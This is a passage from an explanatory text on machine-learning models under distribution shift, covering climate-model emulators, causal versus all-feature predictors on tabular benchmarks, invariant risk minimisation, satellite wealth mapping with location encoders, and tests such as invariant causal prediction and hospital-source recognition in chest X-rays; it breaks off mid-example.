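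Relative humidity avoids the problem because it expresses water vapour as a share of the maximum possible at the air's temperature. It lies between 0 and 1 in any climate, apart from occasional supersaturated air, and its distribution changes little with warming. It is also more directly relevant to storms, because dry air mixing into a rising cloud weakens the cloud.

Beucler and colleagues replaced temperature with plume buoyancy, which measures how strongly air rising from near the surface would be pushed upwards at each height. Warming affects both the rising air and its surroundings, so the difference between their temperatures changes less than either temperature does. Their third replacement was for latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries away from the surface, which they divided by how far the air near the surface is from saturation. The result depends mostly on wind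 and air density.

These replacements are a change of variables using the same underlying measurements, and the researchers didn't decide which to keep by testing for causation. Warming here is mainly covariate shift, and the new variables bring most of the inputs back into the training range.

### Errors before and after

Beucler and colleagues used three climate models: one of an ocean planet, one of an Earth-like planet with continents and seasons, and one of a second ocean planet, simulated by a different method. The first two each had a reference climate, one 4 °C colder and one 4 °C warmer, so the largest difference between climates was 8 °C. The third had only two climates, 4 °C apart.

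The table gives mean squared errors for the first two models, in W²/m⁴. The last column is for a linear regression on the raw inputs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Network, raw inputs | Network, new inputs | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | 2,167 | 422 | 759 |
| Warm ocean planet | Cold ocean planet | 386 | 199 | 328 |
| Cold Earth-like planet | Warm Earth-like planet | 709 | 292 | 508 |
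| Cold ocean planet | Cold Earth-like planet | 1,098 | 297 | 242 |
| Warm ocean planet | Warm Earth-like planet | 1,354 | 1,241 | 507 |
| Cold Earth-like planet | Cold ocean planet | 247 | 312 | 299 |

The networks with raw and new inputs had almost the same error, 172 and 169, in the cold ocean climate where they were trained. In the warm climate, the new inputs cut the error by four fifths to 422, not much higher than the 362 of a network with raw inputs that was trained and tested there. The network with raw inputs trained in the cold climate did much worse in the warm climate than linear regression, whose simplicity limits how wildly it can extrapolate.

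Most of the improvement came from relative humidity. In the part of the tropics that was warmer than anything in training, the raw network's error was about ten times its error in the cold tropics. Replacing humidity alone reduced the error there by a factor of five to ten. Buoyancy helped further, but only when combined with relative humidity. In initial tests, replacing temperature alone seemed to make transfer worse.

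In all three models, maps of heating halfway up the atmosphere show that the raw networks failed in the warm tropics and that the new inputs mostly corrected this. Each network was trained for its own climate model, so the agreement shows that the method works in several models, not that a single network can work in all of them.

The new inputs were less reliable for transfer between an ocean planet and one with continents. They greatly improved transfer from the ocean planet to the Earth-like planet in the cold climate, but hardly helped in the warm one, and they made transfer in the opposite direction worse. This may be partly because the correction for evaporation works less well over land, where soil and plants limit the supply of water. Adding dropout and batch normalization, two standard techniques against overfitting, lowered the error of the new-input networks to 224, 567 and 229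 in these three tests. The error on the warm Earth-like planet was still higher than that of linear regression.

When the training data already included both the cold and the warm ocean climates, the new inputs still gave lower errors than the raw inputs in about 95% of comparisons.

### Selecting inputs by causal discovery

In *Causally-Informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections*, Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues (2024) used the raw variables but left some out. Storms mix air vertically, so conditions at different heights are strongly correlated. A network can therefore predict heating near the ground partly from temperatures far above, even if those temperatures don't directly affect it.

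The researchers used the same kind of ocean planet as Rasp and colleagues, with 94 inputs and 65 outputs. They trained a separate network for each output so that each could have its own inputs, which they selected with an algorithm called PC1. For one output in one grid column, PC1 starts with all the inputs and drops those without a significant correlation with the output. It then drops any input whose correlation disappears once the strongest other input is held fixed. It repeats the test with the two strongest others, then three, until there are no more combinations to test.

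For example, suppose humidity at 2 km affects rain and has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Humidity at 10 km has no direct effect on rain but has a correlation of 0.8 with humidity at 2 km. If that is its only link to rain, its correlation with rain is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Holding humidity at 2 km fixed reduces this correlation to zero, so the algorithm drops humidity at 10 km.

Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues ran the algorithm in all 8,192 grid columns and kept the inputs it selected most consistently. They tried 20 cut-offs for each output and chose the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training climate. On average, 48 of the 94 inputs remained.

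The remaining inputs are causes only if several assumptions hold. The direction of cause and effect is clear, because the simulator calculates the outputs from the inputs at each step. But the method assumes that the data include every shared cause, and the data omit ozone and the water and ice in clouds. The algorithm tests only for linear relationships, which the researchers considered adequate over half an hour. They also chose the cut-offs by prediction error, so the final lists were selected partly for accuracy.

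### Better physics, similar accuracy

The selection removed many links between conditions high in the atmosphere and heating or moistening near the ground. Most of the strongest remaining links connected an input and an output at the same height. Links from temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere to the air above also remained, which makes sense because storms start in the lower atmosphere. When the researchers repeated the selection in climates 4 °C warmer and colder, the selected links were nearly the same.

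Accuracy on stored simulation data was about the same with and without the selection. Equally short lists of inputs chosen at random or by simple correlation gave lower accuracy, so the algorithm had kept useful inputs. Lists chosen by lasso regression, a standard statistical method, gave similar accuracy to the algorithm's. But they still linked the lower atmosphere to conditions in the stratosphere, so accuracy in the training climate did not reliably show whether the links made physical sense.

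The networks differed more when run inside the climate model, where each prediction affects the next step's inputs. With the causally selected inputs, the model correctly produced one tropical rain belt. With all 94 inputs, it produced two rain belts, too little rain, and temperatures that were too cold in the tropics. Causal selection may not explain the improvement, because the 2018 network of Rasp and colleagues also used all 94 inputs and had none of these faults. A stricter selection that kept only 36 inputs on average had faults similar to those of the full set. The researchers acknowledged that training many ordinary networks could also produce a good one, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

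At 4 °C of warming, the networks with selected inputs were at most marginally better than the others, and both did poorly. The worst-case argument for causal features assumes that the modeller knows how the causes affect the outcome at every value they can take, but a network learns this only for values near its training data. Temperature at 2 km may be a cause of heating there, but a network still has to extrapolate when that temperature rises above its training range. Selecting inputs made the model more physically consistent but did not solve this extrapolation problem, which Beucler and colleagues had addressed.

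The two methods can be combined. Undated workshop slides by Beucler on the website of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) present a network that predicts heating in the middle of the lower atmosphere from 11 inputs chosen using both. According to the slides, the network transferred to warmer climates, and causal selection alone also helped in warmer climates. The 2024 paper's results don't support the second claim.

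### Tests inside a running climate model

Beucler and colleagues used stored data, so their results did not show whether the new inputs would help in a running model. *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (2024) reports a test of this in a warmer climate not seen in training. Using relative humidity as an input improved the results, as did other design choices, but these changes could not replace training on several climates.

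Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) tested relative humidity separately in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*. Their network imitated the existing convection formula in the global model ARP-GEM, so they could compare each run with one that used the formula itself. They trained the network on one year of the present climate, then ran the model for five years with the sea 4 °C warmer.

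The model remained stable with either measure of humidity. With raw humidity, the error in average rainfall was 0.65 mm a day in the present climate and 0.98 mm in the warmer one. Relative humidity reduced the error in the warmer climate to 0.85 mm, removing about two fifths of the increase. It also cut the error in the heat radiated to space from 5.0 to 3.7 W/m², but made the results for solar radiation worse. Germain and colleagues had replaced only humidity, so temperatures could still fall outside the training range.

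A network trained on the warmer climate did well in both climates, which is consistent with O'Gorman and Dwyer's results. If a trustworthy simulation of the warmer climate exists, training on it may therefore work better than changing the inputs.

### Learning the variables from data

Finding suitable physical quantities takes expertise and much trial and error. In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) trained a network to learn them instead. One part of the network converts temperature and humidity into new variables, and another uses these to predict the effects of clouds. Training penalises differences between the new variables' distributions in the present climate and in one 4 °C warmer, measured by the Wasserstein distance. Training uses inputs from the warmer climate but never the correct outputs.

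In the present climate, networks given raw inputs and networks given relative humidity and buoyancy both had an average R² of 0.72, and CERA had 0.75. In the warmer climate, R² fell to 0.26 with raw inputs, 0.46 with relative humidity and buoyancy, and 0.53 with CERA. Even the best method lost almost a third of its R². The hand-chosen variables, relative humidity and buoyancy, gave the most consistent results across training runs with different random starting points. These results don't independently confirm the earlier work, because O'Gorman contributed to both papers and both used the same simulations.

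### A climate nobody has observed

Simulations make these tests possible because they supply reference outputs for a climate that doesn't exist yet. The same program calculates storms at every temperature, so the mechanism stays fixed, which nobody can guarantee for wealth or crime. But a low error shows only that a network agrees with the simulator, and such a network will reproduce any errors the simulator makes about storms at 33 °C.

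Even when simulations are available, tests don't always include a change of climate. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) points out that ClimSim, a benchmark for networks of this kind, trains and tests them on ten years of one unchanging climate. It also examines training a model on the cooler season and testing it on the warmer one, which requires no simulation of the future. Where the climate signal was strong enough, the results were a useful guide to how well models trained on 1979–1988 would work in 2019–2025. The test is probably least informative in the tropics, where temperatures change little between seasons and the raw-input networks had their largest errors.

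## Benchmarks that compare causal and ordinary predictors across domains

In the climate simulations, choosing causal inputs hardly improved predictions for a warmer planet, but that was one problem with one kind of data. A benchmark, which is a fixed collection of data sets and test rules, allows a broader comparison because researchers can train many models on the same domains and compare their accuracy in others. Nastl and Hardt compared models restricted to causal features with models that used every available feature, across 16 prediction tasks. The restricted models didn't do significantly better in a new domain on any of the tasks.

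### Tasks and feature labels

Fourteen of Nastl and Hardt's tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) presented in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Its 15 tasks use public data, and each has a yes-or-no outcome and at least one domain held out of training. It includes only tasks where well-tuned standard models had a statistically significant shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domains. Nastl and Hardt left out the home-loan task and added one on health-care use and one on poverty.

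Only three of the 16 tasks hold out a US region. The other 13 hold out a group of people or institutions. For example, one model predicts unemployment among people without a high school diploma after training on people with one, and another predicts students' answers at ten schools after training on about 700 other schools.

Nastl and Hardt labelled the features using social and medical research and a doctor's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A larger set, "arguably causal", also included features that affect the outcome but may be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it. They called a feature anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the outcome.

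In the diabetes task, for instance, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change what they eat after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and past strokes are anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on the causal features, the arguably causal features and all features. They used 12 training methods in eight tasks and 23 in the other eight, which had several training domains with enough data. With three feature sets and 50 settings per method, that makes 42,000 models. They chose the best settings using held-out data from the training domains, without using data from the new domain.

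### Predicting income in New England

The income task is to predict whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 a year, using about 1.66 million records from the US government's American Community Survey. The models train on eight of the nine census divisions and predict incomes in the ninth, New England. The table shows how Nastl and Hardt labelled the 23 features.

| Label | Features |
|---|---|
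| Causal | Age, sex, race, place of birth |
| Arguably causal, in addition to those four | State of residence, ability to speak English, recent childbirth, citizenship, education, occupation, type of employer, usual weekly hours, weeks worked in the past year, worked last week, on layoff |
| Anti-causal | Privately bought health insurance, Medicaid or similar low-income insurance, looking for work |
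| Other | Survey year, marital status, insurance through an employer, Medicare, relationship to the head of the household |

Nastl and Hardt left education, occupation and working hours out of the causal set because, although all three affect income, income can also affect them. Students need money for tuition, and someone who lives partly on investments may choose to work less. A model limited to the four causal features therefore can't distinguish a surgeon from a cashier of the same age, sex, race and birthplace.

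The models with all 23 features were the most accurate, both in the training divisions and in New England. Nastl and Hardt removed features one at a time and found that some in the last row of the table clearly helped. Accuracy in New England fell significantly without marital status, employer insurance, Medicare, the survey year or the relationship to the head of the household. Employer insurance indicates what kind of job a person has, though it doesn't determine their salary. It probably indicates similar jobs in New England and the rest of the country, so it works as a proxy in both.

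Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction on the income data. This method searches for sets of features that pass a test of invariance across the training domains. It rejected every set, so the invariance assumption that motivates using causal features already failed across the training divisions. But the test used data from about 121,000 people, enough to detect differences that hardly matter for prediction. It could also have rejected a truly invariant set if its regression had the wrong form.

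### Results in all 16 tasks

In every task, models with all features had the highest accuracy within error bars, in both the training and the new domains. Some of the differences between these models and those with only causal or arguably causal features were small enough to be due to chance. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal ones in every task, within error bars.

In seven tasks, the models with only causal features essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone. If 90% of patients survive, a model can reach 90% accuracy this way without identifying any patient who will die. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each outcome and gives such a model 50%, and reached the same conclusions.

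The causal models generally did not make up for their lower accuracy by losing less of it in new domains. Models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than the causal ones in seven tasks. The causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they predicted that every patient would survive. Models with all features and models with arguably causal features had indistinguishable losses in 15 tasks.

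Five tasks (income, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and poverty) had anti-causal features. Models that used only these features did no better in the training domains than always predicting the majority outcome, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

This can happen because weak evidence can change a yes-or-no prediction when it adds to other evidence. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A causal feature that multiplies the odds by 6 raises the probability to 40%, and an anti-causal feature that multiplies them by 2 raises it to 18%. Neither alone would change the prediction from "healthy". If the two provide independent evidence, together they raise the odds to 12 to 9, a probability of 57%, and the prediction changes.

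The labels may contain mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check whether a different choice of features would do better. They removed features one at a time from the causal set, added them one at a time to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random sets of features for each of 14 tasks. The full set of features did significantly worse than an alternative in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool.

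The sets that did better there all left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so the one exception favors leaving out a causal feature. Nastl and Hardt call this an oddity without explaining it, but they note that the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones. This is covariate shift, and a model may have learned little about skills that were rare in training. The task also had the largest shift gap in TableShift, at 34.5 percentage points for a standard model.

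### Why weak predictors lose accuracy

Gardner and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was closely related to how much the frequency of the outcome changed. Suppose 70% of people have low incomes in the training regions and 62% do in the new region. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would lose eight percentage points of accuracy, while one that correctly classifies 80% of each income group in both places would lose none.

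The table compares two predictors on the three tasks that hold out a region. Nastl and Hardt report the loss from always predicting the most common outcome in the training domains. Gardner and colleagues report the loss for their best tree ensemble, a standard type of model that combines many decision trees. Their model uses all the features.

| Task | New region | Points lost by predicting the majority outcome | Points lost by the tree model |
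|---|---|---|---|
| Receives food stamps | East South Central | 2.90 | 2.39 |
| Earns at least $56,000 | New England | 7.71 | 1.25 |
| Voted for president | South | 11.11 | 2.58 |

The tree model can use education and occupation to recognise that more people in New England have high incomes. A model with only a few uninformative features will stay closer to the majority prediction and lose accuracy when the majority shrinks. This probably explains part of the causal models' larger losses, because many of them were close to the majority prediction. The causal features could therefore have stable effects and still produce a model with a large shift gap.

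### Invariant risk minimisation

Selecting features by hand is impossible when the inputs are pixels, since no single pixel is a road or a roof. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is designed to learn stable features during training instead. A network converts the inputs into features, and a final linear layer uses them to predict the outcome. IRM trains the network to produce features for which the same final layer is best in every training domain.

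In its common practical form, IRM minimises the sum over domains of

R(f) + λ [dR(wf)/dw at w = 1]²,

where f is the model's prediction, R is its average error in the domain, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the error would change if all predictions were multiplied by a number slightly above 1. It is zero if no small rescaling would improve the predictions in that domain.

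In the earlier example of roads and lamps, the best weight for predicting wealth from brightness alone is 0.8 in the training region and 1 where wealth produces half as much light, so no useful model based on brightness alone can avoid the penalty in both regions. The best weight on road access alone is 1 in both, so that model has no penalty. But a model that predicts the average wealth everywhere has no penalty either. If λ is too large, training can therefore favour a model that is stable because it barely uses its inputs.

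Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of them improved on ordinary methods that used the arguably causal features. In three of the eight tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models using the hand-selected causal or arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that these methods may have found similar causes, or that the scores were similar because all the models had little predictive power.

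Algorithms that select causes from the original features didn't help either. Invariant causal prediction could run on six tasks. It rejected every set of features in four and found no causes in a fifth. In the sixth, it selected two features as causes of unemployment, one of which was whether the person had worked last week. Not having worked is a result of being unemployed, so a feature can pass an invariance test across the training domains without being a cause.

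### Land use and wealth from satellite images

WILDS is a benchmark of distribution shifts in real data, and two of its tasks use satellite images. In Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a model classifies images from more than 200 countries into 62 types of land use, and the images are grouped by continent. In PovertyMap, a model predicts an asset wealth index in African countries that were not in the training data, with places grouped as urban or rural. The PovertyMap score is the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, so it doesn't change if every prediction is too high or too low by the same amount.

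Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, compared several training methods on both tasks. The table gives the average and worst-group scores, as percentages for land use and correlations for wealth.

| Method | Land use, average | Land use, worst continent | Wealth, average | Wealth, worse of urban and rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.1 | 47.6 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
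| IRM | 64.7 | 48.4 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| CORAL | 65.3 | 49.4 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Group DRO | 65.0 | 50.0 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| D³G | 66.9 | 50.4 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

CORAL is designed to give the learned features similar distributions in every domain. Group DRO concentrates training on the groups with the largest errors. D³G trains a separate final layer for each domain and combines their predictions, giving more weight to domains similar to the one being predicted.

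IRM gave no clear improvement on either task. Its gain of 0.8 points on the worst continent is smaller than the standard errors of the two scores (0.9 and 1.3), and it lowered the average by 2.4 points. On PovertyMap, ordinary training had the highest correlation in both columns, although the differences in the worse group are small relative to their standard errors.

Some groups fare much worse than the average. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst continent is almost 20 points below average. The correlations for wealth correspond to an r² of 0.61 on average but only 0.20 in the worse group. As in the aid simulations, much of a wealth model's apparent accuracy may come from distinguishing towns from the countryside.

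### Feeding location into the model

IRM is designed to remove signals whose meaning changes between places. Crasto and Rolf instead gave the model each image's location, so that it could weight the same image feature differently in different places. In the lamp example, such a model could learn a weight of 0.8 on brightness in one region and 1 in the other, rather than discard brightness.

Raw longitude is an awkward input because 179° east and 179° west are close together on the ground but far apart as numbers. A location encoder turns coordinates into features that a network can use more easily. Crasto and Rolf tested two main encoders. The simpler one, WRAP, takes the sines and cosines of latitude and longitude and passes them through a small network. The other, GeoCLIP, had already learned to match Flickr photographs with the places where people took them.

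The model then has to combine the location features with the image features. The simplest way is to concatenate them and train a final layer on both. Another, called FiLM, uses the location to calculate a multiplier and an offset for each image feature. Crasto and Rolf also adapted D³G so that the coordinates determine how much weight each domain's final layer gets.

They also trained the model to predict the domain, such as the continent, from the location features. Training minimises the error of the main prediction plus 0.2 times the error of the domain prediction. This is meant to make the features change where the domain changes, while still letting them vary within a continent. The model uses the domain labels only during training.

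| Method with GeoCLIP | Land use, average | Land use, worst continent | Wealth, average | Wealth, worse of urban and rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 66.0 | 52.8 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Side by side, with domain prediction | 66.2 | 52.0 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| FiLM, with domain prediction | 66.9 | 51.7 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| D³G, with domain prediction | 66.6 | 55.8 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

Compared with ordinary training, the best model for each task raised the worst-group score from 47.6% to 55.8% for land use and from 0.45 to 0.57 for wealth. Both results also beat the highest scores on the WILDS leaderboards in November 2025, which were 51.8% and 0.53. The average score for land use fell by half a percentage point, while the average correlation for wealth rose.

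Crasto and Rolf tried several combinations, and the best one differed between tasks. D³G was best for land use but did little better than ordinary training for wealth. Someone choosing a model for a new map would not know in advance which combination to use, so the top scores are a little optimistic. Simply using GeoCLIP features alongside the image features was more dependable, raising the worst-group score on both tasks and on two other sets of photographs.

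In one of these further sets, the task is to identify the species in a photograph. Location raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 74.6%, and worst-biome accuracy from 53.1% to 70.7%. This makes sense, because knowing where someone took a photograph rules out most of the world's species. In the other set, which contains American photographs grouped as urban or rural, worst-group accuracy rose only from 48.1% to 49.2%.

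GeoCLIP's training on photographs may help explain why wealth predictions improved in new countries, even though coordinates had made random forests worse in regions without training points. Photographs from a city can show its buildings and cars, so the encoder may contain information about places where PovertyMap has no training surveys. WRAP, which starts without such information, raised the worst-group correlation only from 0.45 to 0.48 when used alongside the image features. But with domain prediction it reached 0.52, so the photographs can't be the whole explanation.

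Location is still a proxy in these models, because changing a village's recorded coordinates would change its predicted wealth but not its actual wealth. Location can also become less predictive over time, since a district's coordinates stay the same when its economy changes. For a map of current conditions, though, these results support using location over training the model to ignore differences between places.

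### Missing causes and mild shifts

Nastl and Hardt argue that data like theirs are unlikely to satisfy the assumptions of the theory of causal prediction, but they don't claim to have refuted the theory. The strict causal sets omit some direct causes, such as education in the income task. The arguably causal sets are a fairer approximation, but they contain only recorded causes and may include features that aren't causes.

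Even a correctly labelled cause can have different effects in different regions. For example, race is in the causal set for income because employers discriminate, but they may discriminate to different degrees in New England and Texas. Such a feature may transfer worse than a proxy that is associated with the same kinds of jobs in every region.

Another explanation is that the domains may differ mostly in how common different kinds of people are. Nastl and Hardt point out that if the domains are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier for one is also the best for the rest. Suppose people with a given combination of education, occupation and insurance have a 70% chance of a high income in every region. A high income is then the best prediction for them everywhere, even if they are five times as common in New England. This holds whether the features are causes or proxies, provided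 the chance stays the same.

Yes-or-no accuracy also hides moderate concept shift. If people in some group have a 70% chance of a high income in one region and a 60% chance in a new one, a high income is the best prediction for them in both. But a planner who used the 70% rate to estimate how many of them have high incomes in the new region would overestimate by a sixth. Unstable proxies can therefore harm predictions of amounts, such as village wealth or forest carbon, more than these benchmark scores suggest.

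In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, a strong shift favoured causal features only if it affected the anti-causal features and nothing else. When the outcome, the other features or their shared causes shifted, using all features generally gave the best accuracy.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

Gardner and colleagues report that across TableShift's 15 tasks and 19 types of model, accuracy in the new domain tended to rise with accuracy in the training domain, with a correlation of 0.81. In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues argued that benchmarks with this pattern can't test whether a model relies on unstable proxies.

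For example, one model might use a stable cause and be right 75% of the time in every domain, while another uses a proxy that is right 90% of the time in training. If the proxy is right 80% of the time in a new domain, the second model is more accurate in both places, so higher training accuracy goes with higher accuracy in the new domain. If the proxy is right only 60% of the time, the first model is more accurate there. A benchmark that contains only the first kind of new domain will always favour the second model, even though that model depends on the proxy equally in both cases.

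This limits what we can learn from the 16 tasks about causal features under stronger shifts, but the results are still relevant to someone facing ordinary shifts. If neighbouring regions usually differ about as much as the US census divisions do, using all the features is good advice. Nastl and Hardt put the burden on supporters of causal methods to provide real benchmarks where those methods succeed. They mention promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo on images, including a data set of wild animals.

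Choosing only data sets where a proxy is known to fail would also be unfair, because it would favor causal methods by design. It would be better to choose the domains before seeing results, based on where people intend to use the models. For example, a benchmark for wealth maps might hold out a country after a currency crisis, and one for deforestation might hold out the years after a change in enforcement.

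Hospital records provide one real example of a change that standard splits can miss. Nastl and Hardt describe work by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy fell sharply when the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, but it fell much less when the researchers grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt say this could support causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. A simpler possible explanation is that grouping made the inputs less dependent on how the hospital recorded them, much as using relative humidity made climate inputs less dependent on temperature.

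Even a benchmark with strong shifts can't show what would happen if people acted on a model's predictions. Nastl and Hardt give the example of a model built to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The model could therefore have recommended home treatment for patients who needed intensive care. Testing it in a new hospital with the same policy would not have exposed the mistake, because asthma patients would have had a low death rate there too.

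## Tests of whether a model relies on stable signals

A model can predict well in a new place for the wrong reasons, as the asthma example shows, so its accuracy there isn't enough to determine which signals it relies on. Researchers have developed more direct tests, but a model can pass any one of them and still fail in the next region, so an auditor needs to know what each test misses.

### Relations that hold in every domain

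Invariant causal prediction uses the differences between domains to look for the causes of an outcome. The method, described in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), takes every possible set of features, including the empty set, and tests whether the outcome has the same relation to that set in all domains. It then returns only the features that appear in every set that passes.

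In the faster of the two versions, the researcher fits one linear regression for each set to the data pooled from all domains, then compares the residuals in each domain with those in the others. A set fails if the mean or variance of the residuals differs between domains by more than chance would explain.

The earlier example of roads and lamps shows how this works. Wealth is Y = C + U, where C is road access, and brightness is S = aY + V. In region A, the original training region, a is 1 and C has variance 1. In region B, a is 0.5 and C has variance 2. The table gives the best linear prediction of wealth from each set of features, with its mean squared error.

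| Features | Prediction in A | Error in A | Prediction in B | Error in B | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | No |
| C | C | 1 | C | 1 | Yes |
| S | 0.8S | 0.4 | 1.2S | 1.2 | No |
| C and S | C/3 + 2S/3 | 0.33 | 2C/3 + 2S/3 | 0.67 | No |

Only road access passes, so the method correctly returns it as a cause.

Suppose C has variance 1 in both regions. Wealth then has mean 0 and variance 2 in both, so the empty set passes as well. The empty set and {C} have no feature in common, so the method returns nothing. Roads still affect wealth, but the two regions don't differ in a way that would show it. With a single domain, the method should always return nothing, apart from chance errors, because there is no second domain to compare.

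If lamps work the same way in both regions (a = 1) and only the variance of C differs, both {C} and {C, S} pass, and the method returns road access, the feature they share. This correctly identifies the cause, but someone who only wants to predict wealth in these regions should use both features, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.33. The full list of passing sets can therefore be more useful to a mapmaker than the features common to all of them.

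At a 5% significance level, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning any feature outside the true set of causes. The true set passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, the features common to all passing sets must belong to it. This guarantee depends on the assumptions behind invariance, including that no difference between the domains acts directly on the outcome.

Peters and colleagues expect that breaking this assumption will usually make the method miss causes and only rarely return false ones. If every household in region B receives a subsidy, road access fails the test, and every other set of variables normally fails too. But if the data include tax records that match wealth exactly, those records have the same relation to wealth in both regions. Every set that passes then contains them, and the method returns an effect of wealth as its cause. Something similar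 may explain why the method returned having worked last week as a cause of unemployment in Nastl and Hardt's benchmark.

An analyst with only one data set can split it into artificial domains, provided the outcome doesn't affect the variable used for the split. Villages could be split by latitude but not by brightness. An urban or rural label is doubtful, because growing wealth can turn a village into a town.

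The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so the 36 inputs of the central African biomass model would give almost 69 billion. To reduce the number, Peters and colleagues suggest shortening the list of features with a standard selection method first, or testing only small sets. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) raises the more basic difficulty that analysts can rarely check the result of a causal search with the data at hand. To confirm that road access matters, for example, someone would have to build roads and measure what happens.

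### Recognising where the data came from

A simpler test is to train a second model on the same inputs to predict which institution or region produced them. If it succeeds, and the outcome is more common in some sources than in others, the original model can predict the outcome partly by recognising the source.

An unusually clear example comes from medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the held-out NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

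One clue to an image's source was a metal token that technicians place at the edge, but the network could identify the source without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its ward images without error. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they later looked through the images.

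The source mattered because 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. The table gives the AUC of three pneumonia models, meaning how often each model scores an X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
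| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, far above its AUC on either hospital alone. AUC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three quarters of these pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other comes from the NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

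To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the pneumonia rate was 5% in both, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new patients from those sources but 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 could be due to chance, but the large gain at the training hospitals clearly didn't carry over.

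In the main comparison, the model trained on both sources also had the highest AUC in Indiana, although again the differences could be chance. Although it had the largest shift gap, it may still have been the best model to use at a new hospital. But adding sources doesn't necessarily correct predicted levels. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that combined models from several healthcare databases. The combined model ranked patients better in a database it had not seen, but its predicted risks were still poorly calibrated.

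Recognizing the source from a model's inputs shows only that the model could use it. With map data, recognition will nearly always succeed because rainfall, soils and roofs differ between countries. In central Africa, for instance, the inputs used to predict biomass were enough to locate a pixel to within about 25 km. It is therefore more informative to compare the model with a rule that uses only the source, to measure accuracy within each source, and to retrain with equal outcome rates across sources. Failed recognition doesn't prove that the model's signals are stable, because images from two countries can look alike even though the same kind of roof is associated with different levels of wealth in each.

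### Splitting a loss of accuracy

Once some outcomes from the new domain are available, a researcher can ask why a model does worse there. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares the model's errors on the same mix of inputs in both domains to separate the drop in performance due to covariate shift from the drop due to concept shift.

For example, suppose a model classifies villages as poor or not poor, and the villages are of two types.

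| | Share in training region | Share in new region | Error rate in training region | Error rate in new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowland | 80% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Highland | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

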